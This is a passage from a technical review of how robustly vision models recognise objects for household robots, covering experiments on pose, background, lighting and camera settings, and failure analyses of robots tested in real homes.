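That figure reflects more than orientation, because the random positions also varied the distance to the camera and moved objects off-centre. The correct answers were heavily concentrated among objects close to the camera. Many of the orientations are also ones an object couldn't hold under gravity, such as a bus balanced on its bumper.

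A second experiment tests these changes separately. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 random poses that the network had classified correctly, then gave one setting 100 new random values while holding the others constant.

| What changed | Share of new images misclassified | Smallest change that typically caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Position, left to right | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Position, up and down | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
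| Distance | 81% | 5.4% in the area of the object's box |
| Rotation about the vertical axis (yaw) | 69% | 10.3° |
| Tilt forwards or backwards (pitch) | 83% | 8.0° |
| Tilt sideways (roll) | 81% | 9.2° |

Changing only the camera's distance from the object caused about as many errors as tipping the object over. A robot's distance from objects changes whenever it moves, while most household objects stay upright.

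The last column probably exaggerates how fragile the network is. The starting poses were a random sample of the few it classified correctly, and many of them were presumably borderline. If the starting pose shows a bus from the front at close range, the network may still recognize it after much larger changes.

Alcorn and colleagues also rendered the random poses in bright, medium and dark light. For the median object, accuracy differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between any two lighting levels, and they concluded that lighting wouldn't change their result. But the network got only 3% right, so bad light could hardly lower its accuracy. The test therefore gives little evidence about how light affects the recognition of objects in normal poses.

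Finally, they added unusual poses of the 30 objects to AlexNet's training images. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same categories it was still 89.2%. Learning how one fire engine looks upside down helped the network little in recognizing another. In the iCub experiments, too, more images of the same objects barely improved recognition of new ones.

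### Turning an object on one axis

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks on 17 rendered objects, including a few found in homes, such as a table lamp, a folding chair and a rocking chair. They turned each object about a single axis in steps of two degrees, keeping it centred and at a fixed distance, and showed it on two natural backgrounds and a grey one.

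To rule out poor rendering as the cause of errors, the experiment used only objects that ResNet-50 classified with over 90% accuracy within ten degrees of upright. Beyond ten degrees, the networks' accuracy fell by between 14.5 and 45.5 percentage points, and by 29.5 on average. Accuracy was lowest when the object was rotated by 90 degrees. The most robust network, a large one trained on 300 million images, still classified a chair as a plough and a cannon as a harp in some poses.

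A household robot seldom sees a chair from underneath. The angles it does see are better represented in Common Objects in 3D, a collection of videos that people made by walking around ordinary objects. Abbas and Deny tested networks on about 10,000 frames from ten categories and compared the scores with those on ImageNetV2's photographs of the same categories. The average network lost only 5.2 points, and four networks trained on very large datasets lost almost nothing.

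A good network may lose very little accuracy on views from all the way around a real object, as long as someone keeps the camera pointed at it. The larger losses come from turning the object in ways that a person walking around it never sees. A robot vacuum cleaner does capture such views, from below.

### People and vision-language models

Some views may not contain enough information to identify the object. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) checked this in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* by giving people and models the same images. They rendered 51 objects without a background, upright and turned, and offered two names for each image, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

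| | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, image shown for 0.15 seconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, image shown for 0.04 seconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
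| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The images did contain enough information, since people with enough time got nearly all of them right.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because Ollikka and colleagues chose the turned images with the help of another network, EfficientNet. It got 51 of them right and 45 wrong, and its wrong answers served as the second name for those 45. The five classifiers scored 80.0% on the first group and 54.2% on the second, barely better than guessing. In Abbas and Deny's test, EfficientNet's accuracy fell by only 14.5 points on unusual poses. If images like the second group made up 14.5% of the test instead of 47%, the five classifiers would average about 76%, still far below people.

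Both Gemini models nearly matched people, even on the images that EfficientNet had got wrong, but the other vision-language models did much worse. Ollikka and colleagues couldn't tell from this test why the Gemini models did so well. So by 2024 some models handled unusual poses well, but a robot builder couldn't assume that any particular model would. These models are now at least two years old, and searches turned up no test of 2025 or 2026 models on the same images.

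Choosing between two names is also much easier than a robot's task. A model that can't identify a rotated stretcher may still score "stretcher" higher than "matchstick".

### Background

Classifiers learn from everything in a training picture, including the object's usual surroundings. *iCub World* (Fanello, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2013) showed how much this can matter on robot images. Its dataset, an early version of the iCub collection described above, has 40 grocery items in ten categories.

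They picked ten images per category on which their best classifier scored 99.0%, then cut each image along the object's outline. The classifier got 80.0% right from the object alone and 68.0% right from the background alone, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

Fanello and colleagues conclude that context contributed about 20% of the accuracy. But the scores for the object alone (80%) and the context alone (68%) add up to 148%, so either one must have been enough for at least 48% of the images. Part of the fall from 99.0% to 80.0% may also come from how the images were chosen, because almost any change will lower the score when a test starts with images that the classifier gets right. The 68.0% is better evidence of reliance on context, though the hole left by the object keeps its outline, which may have helped the classifier identify some objects.

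A more natural test supports the same conclusion. This classifier got 89.8% right when the person who had presented the objects for training presented them again, but only 38.2% when someone else did. A new person has different clothes and a different background but also moves the object differently, so context doesn't account for all of the 52-point drop.

These classifiers used the hand-designed image features of the time, and Fanello and colleagues trained them on images the robot took in a single laboratory. A classifier trained on web photographs can't memorise one room in this way, but it can still learn to associate some objects with some kinds of room.

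When Abbas and Deny turned only the background and left the object upright, the weaker networks trained on web photographs lost accuracy, so they must have been using the background. The best networks classified turned objects more accurately when the background turned with the object or was replaced with grey than when it stayed upright. Abbas and Deny interpret this as a sign that a mismatch between object and background makes these networks more likely to misclassify the object.

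Learned context will usually help a classifier in a home. If most of the spatulas in its training photographs were in kitchens, a kitchen background will help it recognize a spatula. It is more likely to misidentify objects that are out of place, such as a hairbrush on the kitchen counter.

The amount of trouble depends on how clearly the robot sees the object. Suppose that a classifier weighs the two kinds of evidence as web photographs warrant, and that an object's appearance and its background vary independently within each category. If hairbrushes and spatulas are equally common, then

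$$\frac{P(\text{hairbrush} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{spatula} \mid \text{image})} = \frac{P(\text{appearance} \mid \text{hairbrush})}{P(\text{appearance} \mid \text{spatula})} \times \frac{P(\text{kitchen} \mid \text{hairbrush})}{P(\text{kitchen} \mid \text{spatula})}$$

Say that kitchens are 20 times as common behind spatulas as behind hairbrushes, which makes the last fraction 1/20. From close up, the object might look 100 times more like a hairbrush, and the classifier favours "hairbrush" by 5 to 1. From three metres, where it is a small smudge, it might look only 3 times more like a hairbrush. The classifier then favours "spatula" by almost 7 to 1. (All these numbers are invented.)

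Context is therefore most likely to mislead a classifier when objects are small, blurred or partly hidden. Misleading context is a particular problem for a robot that tidies up, because it has to find objects that are in the wrong room.

### Size, occlusion, clutter and light in robot recordings

*OpenLORIS-Object* varies four viewing conditions, each at three levels, in images recorded by real robots. The robots carried depth cameras through homes, offices and shopping malls, and recorded 121 objects in 40 categories.

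| Condition | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Strong | Normal | Weak |
| Part of the object hidden | None | 25% | 50% |
| Size in the image, in pixels | Over 200 × 200 | 30 × 30 to 200 × 200 | Under 30 × 30 |
| Clutter | Simple | Normal | Complex |

The team varied one condition at a time and kept the other three at level 1. They recorded every object at every level, with at least 260 views each time. This avoids the main weakness of ARID's small and occluded subsets, which is that they contain different objects.

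Level 1 is an unusually good view for small household objects. With the camera from the earlier pixel calculation, an 8 cm mug has to be as close as 23 cm to span 200 pixels. At two metres, it is in level 3.

Size is also the least well controlled of the four conditions. The team combined the object's real size with its distance because they couldn't separate the two, and the images in this part of the dataset come in three resolutions. Part of the difference between size levels may therefore come from the camera's settings.

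The results are less informative than the recordings. The team was comparing nine methods of *lifelong learning*, in which a network learns a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones. They trained each method on the robot images, moving from level 1 to level 3 of each condition. They published averages over the whole series but not accuracy at each level, so readers can't tell how much accuracy drops when half of an object is hidden instead of a quarter. They also didn't test a network trained only on web photographs.

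One of the averages still gives some information about the conditions. After each training step, the team tested the network on the same objects in the steps still to come, and accuracy was only about 40–50%. Each condition had nine steps, three per level with different views, which gives 36 pairs of a training step and a later test step. In 27 of these pairs, the two steps are at different levels. So even with familiar objects, networks got about half of the images wrong when the view or the conditions were new.

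Light was the hardest of the four conditions on all the averages. This is somewhat surprising, since the ARID results had suggested that small size and occlusion were the main difficulties. The two results don't contradict each other, because Loghmani and colleagues never measured the effect of light. But the ranking depends on how far apart the levels of each condition are. A darker "weak" setting would have made light look harder, and hiding 80% of each object would have made occlusion look harder.

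### Light and camera settings

Three camera settings determine how light affects a photograph. *ISO* sets how strongly the camera amplifies the signal from its sensor, *shutter speed* sets how long it collects light, and *aperture* sets how wide its lens opens. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built a test of all three. They displayed 2,000 web photographs on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen under many combinations of settings, with the ceiling lamps on and off. They named the resulting 202,000 images ImageNet-ES. Each web photograph keeps the same object, pose and background, so any change in a classifier's answer must come from the light or the camera.

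ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy on the new photographs averaged 50.2% across 27 manual settings and was only 32.2% with automatic exposure.

Photographing a screen could itself lower accuracy, but that effect must be small here. ResNet-50 scored 80.1% with the best manual settings, so at most six points of the loss could come from photographing the screen.

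It seems odd that automatic exposure did worse than an average of arbitrary settings. One possible reason is that the camera measured the whole frame, including the dark surroundings, and overexposed the screen. If so, the exact figure is specific to this room, but measuring the whole frame also makes a mug in front of a window too dark. Baek and colleagues conclude more generally that automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures people like. In some of their examples, ResNet-50 misclassifies a photograph of an object that people recognise easily, and correctly classifies one that people struggle with.

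The ceiling lamps changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points under automatic exposure, depending on the model, but by up to 18.2 points at some manual settings. However, a screen produces its own light, so room light affects it less than it affects a mug.

In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) removed this limitation with a second dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the dataset uses photographs of printed images instead of a screen. The team photographed 1,000 pictures under six lighting arrangements and tested twelve models, five of which appear here.

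| Model | Parameters | Original photographs | Screen, automatic exposure | Prints, automatic exposure | Prints, settings chosen by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 million | 88.2% | 51.8% | 21.8% | 45.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 86.0% | 32.1% | 17.6% | 43.3% |
| SwinV2-B | 88 million | 91.9% | 60.0% | 30.8% | 55.3% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 million | 94.9% | 79.0% | 45.5% | 74.4% |
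| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 94.7% | 84.3% | 62.8% | 82.9% |
| Average of all twelve | | 90.7% | 59.8% | 34.2% | 59.8% |

The models differ by at most nine points on the original photographs and by 45 on the prints. As with ObjectNet, most of the difference between a small model and a large one does not show up in the web score.

The last column comes from a method that photographs the print at all 27 manual settings and keeps the picture for which the model is most confident in its answer, without using the correct label. On average, it recovered 25.6 of the 56.5 points lost on prints, so at least 45% of the loss was due to the camera's exposure settings.

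Taking all 27 pictures required 2.41 seconds. On two smaller networks, Baek and colleagues also tried 18 of the settings, choosing those with the shortest exposures, which took 0.16 seconds. For EfficientNet-B0, accuracy on prints then fell from 39.6% to 31.4%, but it stayed well above the 19.9% it reached with automatic exposure. (These figures are lower than those in the table because the team prepared the network differently.)

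A moving robot couldn't use all of these settings. The slowest shutter speed was a quarter of a second, which causes no blur when the camera and the print are both still. A camera panning at 30 degrees a second turns 7.5 degrees in that time and blurs the image across about 76 pixels, most of the width of a mug half a metre away. ImageNet-ES and its successor contain dark, bright and noisy images but no motion blur.

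### Simulated blur and small movements

Researchers usually test how motion blur affects classifiers by simulating it. The ImageNet-C benchmark, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), contains ImageNet photographs altered with 15 kinds of simulated corruption, including motion blur and the blur that occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object.

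A network that does well on simulated image damage may be no better prepared for a real camera in poor light. Baek, Park and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and then on photographs with heavy digital alterations. The alterations raised its score on ImageNet-C, which simulates damage, from 51.0% to 57.4%, but its score on ImageNet-ES, which uses real camera captures, fell slightly, from 49.6% to 49.1%. Replacing half of the ordinary photographs with re-photographed ones raised the ImageNet-ES score to 55.8% and barely changed the ImageNet-C score, which was 51.8%. It is unknown whether the finding also applies to motion blur, because ImageNet-ES has none.

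Motion also makes each frame differ slightly from the one before, and Alcorn and colleagues' table suggests that a small difference may be enough to change a classifier's answer. One of their typical errors followed a shift of two pixels, while a robot panning at 30 degrees a second shifts its picture by about ten pixels between frames. Another followed a change of 5.4% in the area of the object's box. Because area falls with the square of distance, the box grows by that much when the camera gets 2.6% closer, or about 5 cm at a distance of two metres. A robot moving at half a metre a second covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second, or three frames.

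These are the smallest changes that caused errors from a random set of starting poses, so most small movements will not change the classifier's answer. A crop that follows the object would also cancel the sideways shift, but a detector's box tends to move slightly between frames, which reintroduces some of it. So a robot can call an object a mug in one frame and a bowl in the next, even though nothing in the room has changed.

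### Comparing the effects

Some of these results can be set side by side, as points lost from each experiment's own starting score.

| Change | Weakest network | Most robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Real object filmed from all round | 5.2 (average network) | Close to 0 |
| Rendered object turned on one axis | 45.5 | 14.5 |
| Rendered object turned on three axes and made smaller | 78.2 | 24.5 |
| Picture on a screen, automatic exposure | 53.9 | 10.4 |
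| Printed picture in varied light, automatic exposure | 68.4 | 31.9 |

This table excludes the background experiment because Fanello and colleagues selected images that their classifier got right. It also excludes the two-choice test, which uses a different scale, and OpenLORIS-Object, which has no baseline score for a web-trained network.

The losses in the table reflect how severe each experimenter made the test as much as how harmful each condition is. Turning a chair upside down is an extreme change, and few homes are lit like a dark laboratory with two lamps. Comparing the columns is safer, because both networks were given the same test. Better networks lost much less in every row, but the best of them still lost 32 points under poor light and exposure.

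That network, DINOv2-g, dates from 2023, and its successors may well do better. For small objects, the best recent evidence still comes from the 2026 mapping system that missed small and thin things. None of these experiments measures how well a current model recognizes half-hidden objects.

Nor can one add up the rows to get the total loss in a home. Abbas and Deny tested what happens when two changes coincide. They made objects smaller, turned them on all three axes, and then did both. For most networks, the result was close to a simple product:

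$$a_{\text{both}} \approx a_{\text{turned}} \times a_{\text{small}}$$

If a network gets 70% of turned objects and 80% of small ones right, it should get about 56% of small, turned objects right. That is a loss of 44 points, less than the 50 points from adding the two separate losses. But many mild conditions together can still lower accuracy a lot. Five conditions that each leave 85% accuracy on their own would leave 44% in combination, a loss of 56 points, although each alone lowers accuracy by only 15.

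The product rule assumes that each condition causes errors independently of the others, which won't always be true. Blur adds more errors when a mug is distant than when it is close, and a misleading background causes few errors until the object is hard to see. In such cases the combined loss is larger than the product predicts. The combined loss is smaller than predicted when two conditions cause errors on the same images, because each misclassified image counts as only one error.

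These experiments measure how a change affects an otherwise easy picture, which robots rarely get. ImageNet-ES begins with web photographs, so its objects are still as large and well framed as the photographer made them. The rendered objects have no neighbours and are never partly hidden. Even OpenLORIS-Object, which uses real robot images, keeps three conditions at their easiest level while the fourth varies. Measuring how its four conditions interact would require recordings of all 81 combinations of levels.

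## Recognition failures of robots working in real homes

How often a household robot fails depends on more than its classifier's accuracy. The robot may see a mug in dozens of frames and need to recognise it in only one, or it may recognise the mug every time and then drop it. Researchers have tested complete robots on finding or moving objects in homes and sorted the failures by cause, which gives a rough idea of how often recognition errors cause them.

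### From a camera frame to an action

Most of these robots follow similar steps, and *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical sequence. The robot's camera records a colour picture and the distance to each point in it. A detector outlines the objects in the picture, and software uses the distances to mark them on a floor plan divided into 5 cm squares, with a separate layer for each category. The robot explores until a single square is marked in the layer for the requested category, then plans a path to that square.

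One false detection can end a robot's search. If the robot is looking for a couch and its detector mistakes a large armchair for one in a single frame, the robot drives to the armchair and stops. A missed detection does less harm at first, because the robot usually gets more views of the object. But if the detector misses the couch in every view, the map shows that part of the room as explored, and nothing prompts the robot to return.

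Suppose a detector misses a couch in half of the frames that show it, and reports a couch that isn't there in one frame in 1,000 (both numbers are invented). If the errors were independent, a robot that saw the couch in five frames would miss it in all five about 3% of the time, and a 200-frame search would produce at least one false couch about 18% of the time. Real errors tend to repeat from frame to frame, so complete misses are more common than this and searches with a false detection are less common.

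Even when a robot recognises a couch correctly, a bad distance measurement can put it in the wrong square of the map. Such an error can also put an obstacle in an open doorway.

### Large furniture in six unfamiliar homes

Gervet and colleagues tested a wheeled robot in six homes it had no map of, asking it to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. An attempt succeeded if the robot stopped within a metre of any object of that category within 200 steps. The team used a detector, Mask R-CNN, that was trained on COCO's web photographs, without modifying it.

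The robot succeeded in 90% of 60 attempts. Five of the six failures came from the depth sensor, for instance when noise made a doorway look blocked or a mirror produced false distances. The sixth was a failure of exploration, and the team did not blame recognition for any of the six.

The web-trained detector had no recognition failures in 60 attempts, so its true failure rate on this task is probably below about 5%. The rooms were real and unfamiliar, the pictures came from the robot's own 640 by 480 camera, and nobody had retrained the detector on them. This is strong evidence that web-trained vision can work in homes.

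However, the detector was far from perfect on single pictures. In the same study, a model trained on real images had an average precision of 0.50 on real images, where 1 is perfect. The robot could still succeed because it saw each object many times and only had to get near one example of it. The objects were also large. With the camera from the earlier pixel calculation, a two-metre couch spans about 290 pixels from four metres away, while an 8 cm mug spans about 12. COCO also covers all six categories.

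Training on web photographs also prepared models for real homes much better than training on simulated images did. A model trained on simulated images had an average precision of 0.45 on simulated images but only 0.10 on real ones. Gervet and colleagues tested a robot controlled by a single network that turned camera images directly into movements and was trained mostly in simulation. Its success rate fell from 77% in simulation to 23% in the six homes.

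The Mask R-CNN robot did worse in simulation than in real homes. Its simulated success rate was 81%, and recognition errors accounted for 10.1 of the 18.6 percentage points lost. Gervet and colleagues attribute these errors to scanned rooms in which some objects look too distorted to recognise. *Decide Before You Move*, a 2026 paper on searching for objects, also used Mask R-CNN with six categories, apparently in simulation. Its robot settled on a wrong target in 19.2% of 600 searches, which was the largest source of failure. Simulated tests may therefore exaggerate how often a web-trained detector fails in a home.

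### Small objects and perfect labels

*HomeRobot* (Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues, 2023) set a harder task, in which the robot had to move a small object, such as a cup or a stuffed toy, from one named piece of furniture to another in a home it had never seen. The robot used Detic, an *open-vocabulary* detector, which lets users name the objects to look for in words instead of choosing from a fixed list.

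In simulation, Yenamandra and colleagues could replace the detector with perfect labels for everything in view. The table shows how many attempts passed each stage when the robot used skills learned by trial and error.

| Stage completed | Perfect labels | Detic |
|---|---|---|
| Found the object | 66.6% | 21.7% |
| Picked it up | 61.1% | 10.2% |
| Found the destination | 50.9% | 6.2% |
| Put it down there | 14.8% | 0.4% |

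The robot completed the task 37 times less often with the object detector Detic than with perfect labels, and it did worse at every stage. Of the robots that had found the object, 92% picked it up with perfect labels and 47% with Detic. The simulator doesn't model the gripper's contact with the object, so poor gripping can't explain that difference. Of those that had picked the object up, 83% found the destination with perfect labels and 61% with Detic. Of those that had found the destination, 29% put the object down successfully with perfect labels and 6% with Detic. A detector that is wrong moderately often can make a long task fail, because the robot relies on it at each step.

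Even with perfect labels, 85% of attempts failed, about two fifths of them when the robot tried to put the object down. The pictures were simulated, so the difference between the columns may be larger than it would be in a home. The real tests support this. In a three-room test apartment, robots using Detic found the object in 70% of 20 trials, compared with 22–29% in simulation. But the apartment may also have been easier because the objects came from only eight categories.

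In the apartment, one version of the robot completed the whole task in three of its 20 trials (15%) and another in four of 20 (20%). Yenamandra and colleagues attribute many of the failures to Detic's misclassifications but don't give a count.

### A thirteenfold improvement with the same detector

The competition that followed showed how much depends on what a robot does with its detector's output. *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (Yenamandra, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports that 61 teams took part. The winner, UniTeam, which also used Detic, completed 10.8% of tasks in simulation, while the better of the organisers' two programs completed 0.8%.

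The organisers' program applied one confidence threshold to everything. At that threshold the robot often overlooked small objects, but a lower one made it accept the wrong furniture as the destination. UniTeam set a low threshold for objects and a high one for furniture. Detic also sometimes labelled the floor as a table, and the robot would then have tried to put a knife there, so UniTeam discarded any "table" at floor height. Its robot also went to the most probable destination instead of the nearest and searched again after a failed pickup. Some of the gain came from better driving and placing rather than better handling of recognition errors.

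These fixes have a limited effect because the detector was often very confident about the wrong piece of furniture. The third-placed team retrained a different detector, but its robot completed only 2.8% of tasks on the public test, according to *HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report (Team KuzHum)* (2024).

The organisers call open-vocabulary recognition the main bottleneck, and many teams named unfamiliar objects as the hardest part. These judgements are some evidence, because they come from people who spent months working around the problem, but they aren't a count of failures.

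The real-world final adds little evidence because the three best teams had only three trials each, all in one apartment, with a plastic cup, a toy animal and a toy lemon. UniTeam succeeded once. One of the organisers' own programs, which had completed none of the tasks in the simulated final, succeeded twice. So few trials can't show whether the simulation predicts real results, although the organisers describe it as predictive.

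### OK-Robot in ten New York homes

*OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024) combined existing models without retraining any of them. A person first filmed the room with an iPhone in less than a minute. OWL-ViT, another open-vocabulary detector, drew boxes around objects in every frame. CLIP then computed a numerical description of each object, which software stored at the object's location in a three-dimensional map. When someone asked for the "blue body wash", CLIP turned the words into the same kind of description, and the robot drove to the location that matched best. It then used its own camera to plan how to pick the object up.

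The robot searched for objects in pictures that a person had taken with a phone. The person could walk up to a shelf and point the camera at it, which avoids some of the small, badly framed views that a robot records.

Liu and colleagues tested the robot in ten homes, which they left as they found them. It completed 58.5% of 171 attempts to pick something up and drop it somewhere else. About 15% of attempts failed because of what the team calls navigation, 25% because of handling, and the remaining 1–2% when the robot put the object down. The name "navigation" is misleading, because the team used it for attempts in which the robot couldn't properly locate the object using the map. These failures to find the right object made up over a third of all failures.

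If the robot had located every object and handled the additional ones as well as the rest, it would have completed about 69% of attempts. With perfect handling and the same recognition, it would have completed about 83%, so this robot would have gained more from better handling than from better recognition.

The most common individual cause of failure that Liu and colleagues list is retrieving the wrong object (9.3%), followed by a difficult grasping pose (8.0%) and hardware problems (7.5%). These averages include repeat tests in tidied rooms, which probably explains why 9.3% is lower than 15%.

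After two rounds of tidying, the robot completed 82.4% of attempts, and failures to locate the object fell to 4%. But the team also dropped ambiguous objects between rounds, so the earlier failures can't all be attributed to clutter.

Some errors depended more on wording than on vision. The robot failed to find a "grey eye glass box" but found it when the spelling was changed to "grey eyeglass box". It also failed to find an "orange soda can" but could find it as a "metallic golden beverage can", though that description worked before tidying, failed after the first round of tidying and worked again after the second. The team had GPT-4V, a vision-language model, write the descriptions, but a resident would probably use a simpler one, such as "the soda".

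### Robots tested since 2024

The rate of recognition failures has varied widely in later tests. *DynaMem* (2024) describes a robot that updates its map when people move things. In two New York apartments, the robot completed 9 of 17 long tasks. Two of the eight failures occurred because it missed the object or confused it with another.

*OpenGuide* (2025) describes a robot that looks for objects on behalf of people with visual impairments. In 48 trials, 18 in a home and 30 in an office, it succeeded 26 times. Detection errors caused 11 of the 22 failures. In five more, the robot stopped too far from the target for its vision to work well, so 16 could reasonably be counted as recognition failures.

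Among the tests from 2026, *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) has the lowest share of recognition failures. Its robot completed 78.3% of 60 physical trials, and only two failed because it misunderstood what it saw. Most of the other failures were due to poor arm control, a time limit, or the robot not asking a question when a request was ambiguous. The robot in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) searched a building with a laboratory and a kitchen for objects such as a fridge, a printer and a microwave, and succeeded in only 30 of 66 trials. False detections caused 15 of the 36 failures, including five when it was looking for a projector.

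| Test | Place | Trials | Success | Trials lost to recognition | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gervet and colleagues | 6 homes | 60 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 homes | 171 | 58% | about 15% | about 36% |
| *DynaMem* | 2 apartments | 17 | 53% | 12% | 25% |
| *OpenGuide* | Home and office | 48 | 54% | 23% | 50% |
| *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* | Physical test site | 60 | 78% | 3% | 15% |
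| *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* | Laboratory and kitchen | 66 | 45% | 23% | 42% |

The tasks differ too much for the rows to show a trend, so comparisons on the same task are more useful. In *Dynamic Resilient Spatio-Semantic Memory with Hybrid Localization for Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a newer robot completed 62.5% of 80 trials in four real scenes, while DynaMem completed 48.8%. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) compares OK-Robot with a newer system that looks again from other viewpoints when it is uncertain. The newer system failed mostly in handling objects, while visual ambiguity caused more of OK-Robot's failures. This suggests that recognition is causing a smaller share of failures for some robots.

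Recognition errors still cause robots to fail. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a robot completed 71.7% of 60 trials, and one of the two main causes of failure was confusing objects with similar textures in cluttered scenes.

### Why the counts are uncertain

Task success can be much higher than a detector's accuracy, as it was in Gervet and colleagues' six homes. It can also be lower for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as missing labels in the test. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) describes a simulated search in which the robot stopped in front of a television, but the search counted as a failure because nobody had labelled that television as a valid target. Gervet and colleagues examined 217 simulated failures that remained after they supplied perfect labels and a generous time limit. In 157 of them, the robot had reached a suitable object that lacked a label.

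The researchers also assign the causes of failures themselves, without a common rule. If a robot passes a printer without recognising it and then runs out of time, one team may record a missed detection and another a timeout. The robot that searched for printers and projectors had 15 false detections and 14 timeouts, and some of the timeouts may have happened because it missed an object. A failed grasp may likewise result from a badly drawn outline of the object.

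Most of the samples are small. Nine successes in 17 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 31% to 74%. In the real-apartment test in *LocalNav* (2026), a robot searched one apartment for four targets: a sofa, a piano, a bathtub and a person at a table. The tests in the table cover about 20 homes, far too few to show how failure rates vary between the kinds of households that Dollar Street compares.

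### What robot makers have disclosed

Companies that sell household robots could collect far more evidence than this, but they publish little of it. The best-known information about one company's training images came from a leak. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review published Eileen Guo's article *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet. How did screenshots end up on Facebook?* The magazine had obtained 15 screenshots of pictures that robot vacuums had taken inside homes. Workers in Venezuela who labeled objects in such pictures had posted the screenshots in private online groups.

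iRobot, which makes the Roomba, confirmed that its robots had recorded the pictures in 2020. It replied that they came from development robots with modifications that it had never sold to consumers, and that the people using them were employees or paid testers who had agreed in writing to send back data, including video. It also said that it was ending its relationship with the service provider responsible for the leak.

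iRobot told the magazine that over 95% of its image dataset came from real homes, and that it had sent more than two million images to Scale AI, a data-labelling company. So at least one major seller did not consider web photographs enough and paid to collect and label its own. This doesn't show how much accuracy the home images added, because iRobot didn't publish a comparison.

Newer companies also want data from homes. In September 2025, Figure, which builds humanoid robots, announced a plan to record people's everyday movements in homes managed by the property company Brookfield. The following month, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid for the home, and said that its staff could operate the robot remotely, with the owner's permission, for chores it hadn't yet learned. Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up, has published a study testing how many training homes a robot needs.

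The announcements from Figure and 1X describe how the companies will get data, but not how often their robots mistake one object for another. To be useful, an error rate would need context such as the number of homes, the objects the robot had to find, and whether a person could step in when it made a mistake.

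## What happens when the training data or the robot's behaviour is changed

If a remedy restores accuracy, the problem it targets was probably one of the causes of the loss. Fine-tuning on robot images recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy on ARID and at least half on iCub's images, so some of the loss came from a mismatch between training and test images. But fine-tuning changes the objects, views, light and camera in the training images all at once, so narrower remedies are better for finding out which of these matters. A failed remedy is weaker evidence about the cause, because the method itself may have been poor.

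### Cropping and zooming web photographs

D'Innocente and colleagues tried to prepare networks for the badly cropped objects in robot images by altering ImageNet's photographs. They enlarged the boxes that people had drawn around objects by 20% and cut out the contents. During training, they took patches from random positions in these crops and magnified them by a random factor between one and two, so the network often received only part of an object.

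The researchers trained AlexNet and a newer network, Inception-v3, on the altered pictures, and trained other copies on whole photographs. They then used each network's internal outputs to describe every robot image, and trained a simple classifier to name the objects from these descriptions. Because this classifier always learned from labelled robot images, the test only shows whether cropping made the descriptions more useful.

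With Inception-v3, accuracy rose by 4.5 points to 92.5% on JHUIT-50 and from 88.8% to 91.8% on the Washington turntable images. It did not rise on HelloiCubWorld, which shows seven kinds of object held by a person or by iCub. Accuracy there was already very high, and D'Innocente and colleagues consider the differences statistically insignificant. AlexNet had more room to improve, and its best score on the images in which iCub held the object rose from 94.1% to 97.9%.

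Inception-v3 gained 4.6 points on JHUIT-50 without any zooming, so the gain came entirely from cropping. On the turntable images, cropping alone gave 1.2 of the 3.0 points gained. Some of the benefit of cropping may come from extra training examples, because a photograph with three boxed objects yields three crops.

The team also shifted the turntable crops at random by 30% to imitate a detector that misses its target. AlexNet lost 8.2 points when trained on whole photographs and 6.7 when trained on zoomed crops, so training on zoomed crops made it only slightly more tolerant of bad crops.

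The framing of web photographs therefore reduces accuracy on robot images, but only by a few points in these tests. Other changes to the training images gave similar gains of 5.3 points on ARID and 2.4 on ObjectNet. ResNet-50 lost 57 points on ARID, so most of that loss must have other causes, or causes that cropping and resizing can't fix. For example, a magnified photograph of a mug still has far more detail than a mug that spans 15 pixels.

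### Teaching a robot the objects in one home

A household robot could also learn from its owner, who would hold up each object and name it. In *Object Recognition with Continual Open Set Domain Adaptation for Home Robot*, Kishida, Chen and colleagues tested how well a robot taught this way recognises objects lying around a room. They rotated 160 objects by hand in front of a Toyota robot, against a plain background. The objects came from 16 categories, such as cups, socks and scissors, with ten in each. The robot then made 22 trips around an experimental home, half in daylight and half at night with the lamps on. The team put objects in plausible places and moved them between trips.

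The classifier had to tell the 160 objects apart and reject everything else. Even when it didn't have to reject anything, a ResNet-18 network trained only on the handheld images named 15.6% of the known objects correctly, compared with 0.6% for guessing.

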